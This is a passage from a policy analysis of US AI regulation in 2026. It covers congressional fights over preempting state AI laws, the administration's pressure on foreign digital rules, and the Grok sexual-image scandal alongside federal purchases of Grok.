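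Bullock's main objection was to the preemption clause. He would have accepted replacing only the state laws on catastrophic risk with federal ones, but he thought a court would probably read "specifically regulating" more broadly than that. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase. The problem seems fixable, since Congress could list the laws it means to replace. That would not have satisfied many of the draft's opponents, who wanted states to be able to go further than federal law.

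### Why Democrats split over it

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day of its release. Co-chairs Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Gottheimer said in a statement that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)). House Democrats had created the commission in December 2025 to work on AI policy through 2026. Lofgren and Pallone were also co-chairs because of their committee posts, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025).

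The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption clause. Two weeks later, more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked congressional leaders to reject the bill (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)). The groups said they did not oppose a national approach. They wrote in their letter, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026)). Bonta had asked for the same thing in 2025.

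On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They worried that the freeze would keep them from responding while AI was advancing quickly. Three years would be a long time to wait. Mythos had changed Trahan's own mind within two months, and a state that saw a new danger in how companies train models could not have passed a law about it until the clause expired.

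Trahan had a reasonable answer to some of this. States would keep their laws on discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. Most states have no law on advanced models, so a federal law would bring new protection to most of the country. She also secured duties that the White House had left out in March. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

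The disagreement was partly about tactics. Trahan wanted to make a deal with Republicans immediately. Lieu agreed that the matter was urgent but said Congress needed a real consensus. He planned to give the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a party framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that he made the comment to reporters in June, five months before the election. A party that expects to win a majority has little reason to give up state laws for a compromise it could improve on in January. Waiting meant at least another half-year without federal rules.

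Lieu added that the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders. Republicans weren't united behind the draft either. Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte. Industry groups also had objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The two parties still cooperated on less divisive matters. On 25 June the House Science Committee passed ten AI bills with Lofgren's support (Office of Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026)). Foushee, who had rejected Obernolte's draft three weeks earlier, joined him on a bill to give the model-testing office a permanent basis in law. McBride joined him on another, about how companies document their models. Judging by Lofgren's descriptions in *Opening Statement at Full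 Committee Markup* (2026), the ten bills mostly tell agencies to write guidance, set technical standards, and pay for research and training. They would help a future regulator but would not replace SB 53.

### From one bill to three

With no federal AI law in place, the administration used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock wrote that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Congress had designed export control powers for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting the decision. Earlier that month Trump had signed an order for federal reviews of new models before release, but companies could choose whether to take part.

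Obernolte and Trahan then took a smaller, separate bill from their draft, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July. It provided for audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would still preempt states in part by barring some new state obligations on developers.

Trahan later revised the bill. By 4 December it was one of three major proposals in Congress for regulating advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer. The second was the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The third, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft and had one Republican backer.

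| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations of models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government can block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |
| Main differences | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

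All three bills go well beyond the June draft in letting the government stop a model. They differ most in when a developer would have to satisfy the government. Under Schiff's bill, a company would need permission before every release of an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would be present at the company while it was building one, though most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Trahan's revised bill is the least strict of the three. It is a little odd in that the government could block a dangerous model without having set binding standards for what counts as safe.

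Trahan's position on state laws has changed a great deal since June. Each of the three bills would let a state keep a stricter law, making the federal rules the "floor" that Bonta and the consumer groups wanted. None would give Kratsios his single national rule, because a developer would have to meet the federal requirements and those of any state that went further. The bills address the Democrats' complaint about unprotected citizens in a way that leaves much of the administration's complaint about a patchwork of state laws unresolved.

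### Kratsios's return to the committee

Kratsios testified to the full Science Committee in the summer of 2026. By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft had divided the Democrats. Both developments gave them something new to ask about state laws, but they seem to have used their time on science funding instead.

Lofgren asked whether the White House was interfering in grants from the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research. Kratsios denied it. Whitesides cited figures showing that the number of foundation grants fell 55 percent between 2024 and 2026, and Kratsios promised to look into it, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). Neither that report nor Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed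 scientific research* (2026) mentions a question about state AI laws. Both reporters would probably have mentioned sustained criticism on the subject, though they could have missed a brief exchange.

It is unclear whether Kratsios answered written questions after the January hearing. He left several matters open that day, and neither press report mentions a later answer on them.

### After the November elections

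Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, especially on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters chose the Democrats' position on preemption.

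The change of control means that, from January 2027, Democratic chairs will decide which AI bills get a hearing and will be able to subpoena documents and witnesses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Democrats could, for example, demand the Commerce Department's unpublished work on its list of onerous state laws or ask how the Justice Department chooses its cases.

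Passing a law will be harder. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump can then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. He has asked for a law that stops states from regulating AI development. If he insists on it, the Democrats may have to offer him some preemption in return for his signature, as Trahan offered Obernolte in June.

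## The campaign against foreign AI rules

Congress could replace the states' AI laws with a national one, but the administration has to persuade or pressure other governments to change theirs. In his opening statement on 14 January, Kratsios said the administration continued to "push back against global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, and to defend American companies from "stifling regulatory regimes" abroad. He later told Rouzer that the European Union's AI Act was "a terrific example of a mistake".

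No Democrat at the hearing challenged either remark. (The introduction to Lima-Strong's transcript has Kratsios resisting AI rules at "AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group, but the written testimony published by the House Science Committee has APEC.)

Foster came closest to the subject when he said that every EU citizen would soon be able to prove their identity with a phone, using standards that NIST had developed but the United States had never put into use. He was complaining about American delay and did not mention the campaign.

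One day before the hearing, a State Department official threatened Britain over its investigation of the chatbot Grok. Somewhat surprisingly, neither Lofgren nor Friedman asked about the threat, although both raised Grok with Kratsios.

### The UN and the Delhi summit

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to stay in these bodies and argue for lighter rules.

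Kratsios was blunter at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, when he said the United States "totally" rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. The General Assembly had recently agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel writes reports and the dialogue is a meeting, so neither can order a company to do anything. The administration's worry makes more sense if it is about what such bodies might become.

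Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still joined the summit's non-binding declaration, after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

Kratsios does not oppose every international agreement on AI. Beyer reminded the subcommittee that Kratsios had led American work on the AI recommendations that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Kratsios also told Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, that the administration had directed NIST to prioritize international AI standards. He said American technology would spread more easily if those standards matched American values.

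Kratsios's position on foreign AI rules is hard to reconcile with his argument about the states. If 50 sets of rules are too many for a start-up, nearly 200 should be worse, and a single international rule would be the obvious solution. He could reasonably answer that the UN would be slow, would probably choose strict rules and would give China a say in them. But that would mean he cares more about what the rules contain and who writes them than about how many there are.

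### Tariffs and visas

The administration applied most of its pressure through trade. In a memorandum on 21 February 2025, Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a 3 percent levy on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept such taxes or similar digital rules.

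The EU was less willing to change its rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels on 24 November 2025 and linked lower American tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules. Three weeks later the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral.

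In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the State Department would refuse visas to foreign officials who censor Americans. On 23 December the department barred five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, who as an EU commissioner had overseen the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Another was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. None of the five was a serving official, since Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier and the other four worked for private organisations.

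Very little of this concerned AI law. Canada's tax would have applied to search engines as well as chatbots, and the visa bans were about social media. Kratsios's sentence about "stifling regulatory regimes" therefore describes a broad campaign against digital regulation, in which the AI Act is only one target.

### What the AI Act requires and what Europe delayed

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams. These suppliers must manage the risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and make sure a human can oversee the system. The Act adds no duties for most ordinary software, such as spam filters.

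Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Grok. Their developers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Kratsios called this "one-size-fits-all", which is a poor description. A law that treats exam marking differently from spam filtering regulates by use, the approach he told Rouzer he preferred. Duplication would have been a stronger complaint. A company selling an AI diagnostic tool in Europe may have to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, whereas Kratsios wants the FDA alone to handle such products in the United States.

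He also said that the European approach leads to "less innovation". Nobody could have measured that effect for most of the AI Act in January 2026, because the high-risk duties had not begun then and still have not.

| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
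| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" tools | Not in the 2024 law | December 2026 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. Lutnick was in Brussels demanding looser digital rules within a week of the proposal, but Europe had several reasons of its own for the delay. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies faced a deadline without knowing exactly how to meet it. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked in July for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the EU's report on its weak competitiveness,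 also wanted the high-risk stage paused.

The details of the delay also suggest that American pressure was not its main cause. The EU postponed duties that also apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers, but kept the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and xAI. If American pressure had been the main cause, one would expect the EU to have postponed those rules instead. The pressure had been building all year, however, and may still have made the Commission readier to act.

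The same changes that relaxed the EU's timetable for hiring software also tightened its rules on the kind of images that had made Grok notorious. They added a new ban to the act, outlawing AI tools that undress people in pictures from the first week of December 2026, as Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### The case for the campaign

The administration's case starts with cost. Kratsios's argument about fixed costs also applies abroad. A small American developer that can't afford a lawyer in Brussels may not offer its product in Europe, which would hurt both the developer and its potential customers there.

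Some of the administration's complaints about censorship also have substance. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to things as broad as civic discourse and elections, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. A company facing such a fine has good reason to delete posts it is unsure about, including lawful ones. It may also apply the same rules to all its users, including Americans. In August 2024 Breton published a letter to Musk about his duties under the DSA, just before Musk interviewed Trump, then a candidate for president, on X. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, but it is still the best evidence that a European official might use the law to influence American political speech.

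Kratsios told the subcommittee that he had travelled the world during the first Trump administration to warn other ministers about Huawei's 5G equipment, but by then "the damage had already been done". He wants American AI to become the standard abroad before Chinese companies can establish themselves there, as Huawei did. Foreign rules that slow American companies could make them lose their lead.

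This argument supports the export programme better than it supports the attack on the AI Act. Chinese companies that sell AI in Europe must also obey the act, so it gives them no obvious advantage. American threats of tariffs or visa bans could also push allies towards suppliers outside the United States. At the hearing, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, recalled warning that Biden's chip export rule might do the same. Kratsios promises foreign governments "sovereign AI capabilities" built with American technology, and some of those governments will presumably want to write their own rules for it.

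### What Democrats said elsewhere

Democrats had criticized the campaign before the hearing, mostly over online speech. On 3 September 2025 the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on whether European laws threatened American speech and innovation. Nigel Farage, leader of Britain's Reform UK party, testified against the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, called him a "free speech impostor" and argued that Trump was the one endangering free speech. He also told Farage to make his case in the British Parliament, which was sitting that day.

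The second remark is more useful for judging the campaign. British voters can elect a parliament that will repeal the Online Safety Act, just as American voters can elect a Congress that will change American law. A foreign government that threatens Britain until it changes the law bypasses British voters. Every country lobbies its allies over laws that hurt its exporters, which limits this argument, but lobbying a government is different from barring its country's campaigners from entry.

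In the press release *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026), issued two days after Kratsios testified, House Science Committee Democrats said that countries such as the United Kingdom had taken steps to hold Musk accountable while the Trump administration had "remained silent". The release accompanied a letter to Musk signed by Lofgren and eleven colleagues. Seven of the twelve had spoken at the hearing, including Foster, Beyer and Friedman.

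That was not quite right. The State Department had been outspoken that week, but its warnings were directed at Britain. Kratsios had also told Lofgren that misuse of AI tools "requires accountability". The Democrats missed the stronger criticism that the administration had publicly threatened Britain for investigating the images.

Some Democrats share the administration's objections to particular foreign rules. In 2023 Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and his Republican counterpart, Mike Crapo, urged the Biden administration to act against Canada's digital services tax. In February 2025 Wyden and Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, urged the Trump administration to resist a secret British order that would have weakened the encryption of Apple's cloud backups. The next month Lofgren joined them in asking the British court hearing the case to open it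 to the public.

Lofgren is therefore not opposed to American politicians interfering with British technology rules. She objected to the Apple order because it would have made users less safe. A demand that platforms stop the spread of sexual images of children is meant to make people safer, so she could support it without contradicting herself.

### Grok as a test

The foreign response to Grok shows how the campaign worked. In early January 2026, several governments acted within days of users making the chatbot produce sexualized images of real women and children. AFP's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images* (2026) reported that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. India complained to X, which removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts.

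British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on 9 January that he wanted "all options to be on the table", including a ban on X, but Britain did not block anything. Three days later Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had broken the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The court may agree only if blocking is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm in Britain.

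America responded on 13 January, when Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under-secretary for public diplomacy, told GB News that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". She added that America would wait to see what Ofcom did, as quoted in Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation*. She had also accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style" ban on X to protect women from "bikini images", according to City AM's *Trump official warns UK on ‘Russia-style’ X ban after Grok row*.

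The Telegraph reported that the State Department was considering travel bans on British officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*. Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, repeated another Telegraph claim, from an unnamed source, that American officials had drawn up plans to subpoena Ofcom staff who visited the United States.

Rogers had a reasonable point about blocking X, which would have cut off millions of British users from lawful political argument because of images that a minority had made. But her warning covered whatever Ofcom decided to do, not only a ban, and the investigation was a poor basis for an argument about censorship because it concerned intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act against the first, and American law forbids the second. As Vergnolle writes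 of the European inquiry, this is the kind of content "where the content's illegality is least in doubt".

Techdirt, a technology blog, accused Washington of hypocrisy. Congress had passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court had upheld the law. The administration could answer that Congress was responding to a hostile foreign government, not to what users posted. That difference is real, but the TikTok law is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a democracy should never block a large platform.

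The administration seems to have made no comparable public threat against Indonesia or Malaysia, although both countries had blocked Grok. This may be because the British market is larger and a ban there would have set a more influential precedent.

| | Action on Grok | American response | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked it on 10 January | No comparable threat reported | Access restored on 1 February |
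| Malaysia | Blocked it on 11 January | No comparable threat reported | Access restored on 23 January |
| Britain | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Open threat of retaliation | Undecided in October |
| EU | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Pressure to enforce the DSA less strictly | Undecided in early December |

Malaysia restored access to Grok after X announced more safety measures, and the Philippines, which blocked Grok on 16 January, lifted its ban five days later on similar terms. Blocking got quick promises, but it is hard to say how much it achieved. X had already announced new restrictions on 14 January, when it was also under pressure from Ofcom, the European Commission and a new investigation by California's attorney general. Reuters later found that Grok would still make sexualized images of people despite the restrictions, even when told that they had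 not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Ofcom's investigation has been slow. On 15 January the regulator welcomed X's changes but kept the case open (Ofcom (2026)). On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside those on protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom had found during the investigation that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography on X. This problem was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision, and promised another update by the end of the year.

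British law was also narrower than the American warnings suggested. Ofcom could investigate images shared on X but not those made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of image generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The DSA requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service in advance. The EU is investigating whether X did so before building Grok into the platform in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If she is right, the DSA did not hold back the launch of Grok's image tools, because X never did the required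 risk assessment for them.

She worries that American pressure could weaken the Commission's resolve. The pressure is real, but the lack of a decision after ten months is not good evidence that the pressure has worked. The Commission took two years over an earlier case against X, which ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, and Ofcom has been no faster.

Washington did most to help X in Europe in the earlier case, which did not concern Grok. The Commission found, among other things, that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches. X still wanted the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and on 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support the company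 there. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

Cook and Chan counted this as the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after one in July in a pollution lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. The department had earlier filed on xAI's side in Colorado and Minnesota, so by the end of September it had helped Musk's companies in at least four cases. That makes it harder to present the campaign as a general defence of American innovators.

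There is also little sign that the EU enforces its rules only against American companies. In November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings against two Chinese-owned companies, Temu for illegal and unsafe products (Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026)) and TikTok for a feed that leads users into harmful "rabbit holes" (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). However, X was the first company fined under the DSA, and the act's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, many of which are American.

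The pressure has not stopped the European Commission from pursuing American companies. On 3 December it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Grok case gives some support to the complaint that there are too many regulators. Ofcom, the European Commission, California's attorney general, Paris prosecutors and the data protection authorities of Britain, Ireland and Canada all investigated. In June, the Canadian privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. Answering seven authorities is expensive, but their demands were compatible. A version of Grok that reliably refused to undress real people would have dealt with the central complaint in each place.

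## Federal payment for Grok after the sexual image scandal

The American government was a customer of Grok in January 2026, while other governments were investigating it. Lofgren and Friedman both asked Kratsios why. Lofgren's questions were about the sexual images, and Friedman's were mostly about antisemitic posts from the previous summer.

### What the image feature did

In December 2025, xAI added an Edit Image feature to X that let users ask Grok to alter a photograph, including one of a stranger. Many users asked it to sexualize pictures of women, and some asked for the same with pictures of children. Grok often posted the result as a public reply, where the person in the photograph and her followers could see it. Private "nudify" apps had existed for years, but they did not publish their output on a large social network.

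The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children between 29 December and 8 January. The State Department had just barred the group's head, Imran Ahmed, from the country. The group counted the sexualized images in a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in those eleven days, then scaled up the result. The estimate implies that the sample contained about 100 sexualized images of children, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000.

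The estimate depends more on the definition of a sexualized image than on sampling error. The researchers counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and they had to judge ages from appearance. They had not seen the original photographs, so they could not say how many images were made by altering photographs of real people without their consent.

Three senior Democrats repeated the figure in a letter to Musk, along with an estimate of at least 1.8 million posts of sexualized images of women, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Investigate Elon Musk’s Grok for Spreading Rampant Non-Consensual, Sexualized Content* (2026). The second estimate came from the New York Times, which judged that about 41 percent of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualized images of women. The three Democrats also cited a researcher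 who counted 7,751 sexualized images in one hour. At that rate Grok would have made about two million in eleven days, so the count and the estimate are roughly consistent.

A smaller study by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, looked at more than 20,000 of Grok's images. More than half showed people wearing very little, most of them women, and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be under 18, AFP reported.

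Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* gives the lowest figure. In it, a coalition of advocacy groups put the rate on 28 December at about one non-consensual sexual deepfake per minute. The hourly count works out at nearly 130 sexualized images a minute. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since these requests spread quickly around the new year. The coalition also counted a narrower category, since not every sexualized image is non-consensual.

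Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That doesn't directly contradict the estimate that Grok made 23,000 sexualized images of children in under two weeks, which includes images of children in swimwear. Even if the researchers overcounted tenfold, the total would still be more than 2,000.

### What xAI changed

xAI had been warned. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had asked for federal investigations of Grok Imagine, an earlier image app from the same company. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats argued that the abuse of Edit Image was therefore "clearly foreseeable".

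In the second week of January, the company first responded by limiting image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The best argument for this is that a payment card makes a user easier to trace, but Lofgren thought it made things worse. She told the hearing that Musk would now collect $3 a month from people who wanted such images and that he had "created a revenue stream for child pornography".

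On 14 January, the day of the hearing, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Two days later the House Science Committee Democrats pointed out that there was no sign the block covered the separate Grok app. Later that month NOTUS, a Washington news site, wrote that several reports had found the restrictions easy to get around.

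xAI's fullest account of its child safety work came in April, after Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company. Fernández (2026), who runs xAI's government affairs in the Americas, replied that it had "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation". He said xAI had sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearing house to which American companies must report such material. It had already sent more than 127,000 in 2026.

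The center had complained in late 2025 that xAI's reports lacked details the police needed. Fernández wrote that by 10 January the company had resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. It had also rebuilt its system so that every report in 2026 included any names, email addresses and phone numbers the company had.

This is an improvement, and it should help the police find offenders. But xAI was reporting about three times as many cases per day in 2026 as in 2025, which could mean better detection, more abuse or both, so the numbers are hard to interpret as evidence of safety. Reporting also comes after somebody has tried to make or share an image. Fernández did not mention Edit Image in the letter or explain why the company had released it without stronger limits.

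### What the government had bought

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies. On 25 September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, then xAI's newest models, for 42 cents. The offer runs for 18 months, until March 2027. xAI also promised engineers to help agencies set up Grok, some training, and the option to upgrade to subscriptions with higher usage limits and federal security approval.

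Rivals had made similar offers. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 a year, and Google, Microsoft and Meta charged less than a dollar, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The companies presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay more later.

A deal for Grok had reportedly fallen through in the summer because of the antisemitic posts. GSA's AI safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias and tried to reproduce the problem. The agency cleared Grok 4 for use after those tests, and an official told FedScoop that GSA was "continuously monitoring" the model. The original tests could not have covered Edit Image because it did not yet exist.

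Democrats had objected to the government's handling of Grok well before the sexual image scandal. In July 2025, Robert Garcia of California and Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, both on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to GSA that they worried agencies could adopt Grok without the privacy and security checks the law requires. They asked for GSA's correspondence with xAI and the financial disclosures of the staff evaluating xAI's models, according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*.

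The Pentagon's contract was far larger. In July 2025 it chose xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, though the companies were not guaranteed that amount. On 12 January 2026, two days before Kratsios testified, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's model inside the Pentagon's network. Friedman told the hearing that Grok would run on every classified and unclassified network in the department.

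Lofgren said the president was sending taxpayers' money to xAI "through a deal made in September" and that the government was "paying Elon Musk to give perverts access to a child pornography machine". The September deal was GSA's, and it charged each agency 42 cents. If a hundred agencies had joined, xAI would have received $42. GSA's announcement did not name any agency that had signed up. The agreement covered two text-based reasoning models for official work, and federal staff did not need X's public image editor to use them.

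Friedman's point about the Pentagon contract was more relevant to federal spending. Lofgren's argument would have been stronger if she had talked about endorsement and leverage. A government contract helps a company win other customers, and suspending a 42-cent agreement until xAI fixed the problem would have cost taxpayers almost nothing.

### Lofgren's five questions

Lofgren put five questions to Kratsios in one run, without stopping for a reply.

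| What Lofgren asked | What Kratsios replied | Did he answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Did he take part in the decision to let agencies use Grok? | He was not involved in GSA's procurement decisions | Yes |
| Was the GSA agreement still active, and were agencies using it? | He had no specific insight into federal procurement | No |
| Had he taken any step to suspend agencies' use of Grok? | He was not personally involved with Grok "in any way" | Only by implication: no |
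| Had he briefed Trump on what had happened? | Nothing | No |
| Had he contacted the Justice Department, the FCC, the FTC or GSA? | Nothing beyond his remark about GSA procurement | No |

Lima-Strong writes that Kratsios "declined to answer" whether he had discussed Grok with the president or the Justice Department. In the transcript, he never gets to those questions, but he doesn't refuse to answer them. Lofgren had asked all her questions at once, which made it easy for him to leave some out. She used the rest of her time for a reply and figures on manufacturing jobs, and did not repeat any of the four questions he had left unanswered. She answered one of them herself, saying "yes, the GSA is doing this".

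Kratsios plausibly had nothing to do with the purchase, since OSTP doesn't buy software for other agencies. But Lofgren had asked whether he, as the president's science adviser, had told the president about the biggest AI scandal of the month, and he could have done that without any role in procurement.

### Who was misusing what

Kratsios defended the administration's general approach, saying it was committed to the dignity, privacy and safety of children. He said misuse of AI "requires accountability", not necessarily "blanket restrictions" on using or developing the technology, and that federal employees who misused a government AI system should lose their positions. He referred Lofgren to an April 2025 OMB memo on how agencies should use AI, and cited the Take It Down Act as a guardrail that Trump had accepted.

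The principle here is sensible, since people can misuse almost any image software and a ban would also stop its harmless uses. But Lofgren had asked only whether the government had stopped using one company's product until that company fixed a fault. Any large customer might do that. She had not proposed a blanket restriction, and xAI would have remained free to develop what it liked.

Kratsios's point about federal employees did not address the complaint, which was that members of the public were making sexual images on X with a tool the company had given them. Nobody at the hearing had accused officials of making such images on government computers. Lofgren replied that even if the government fired employees who created pornography with Grok, it would still "be paying Mr. Musk until he creates a barrier to this misuse". Friedman later asked Kratsios to commit to ending partnerships with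 AI companies that break the law, as she thought xAI had done with the images. Kratsios again replied that employees who misuse AI tools should be held accountable.

The OMB memo, M-25-21, was awkward to cite because critics of Grok were already relying on it. In a letter to OMB, Public Citizen's coalition of 30 groups argued that the memo requires agencies to stop using an AI system when they cannot adequately reduce its risks, and that this applied to Grok. The coalition wanted OMB to suspend Grok's place in the GSA programme, investigate how the government had approved it, and publish the safety tests. This was the coalition's third letter, after two in 2025, and it sent a copy to Kratsios's office.

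The coalition probably read too much into the memo. The duty to stop applies to "high-impact" AI, which roughly means a system whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on somebody's rights or safety. Using Grok to decide who gets disability benefits would count, but using it to summarize a report would not, however badly the same company's product behaves on X. The memo also exempts national security systems, and so leaves out much of what the Pentagon does. It gives agencies good reason to be careful with Grok, but it doesn't oblige GSA to remove it from the catalogue. (The coalition had a separate argument, based on the administration's rule that federal AI should be truthful and neutral.)

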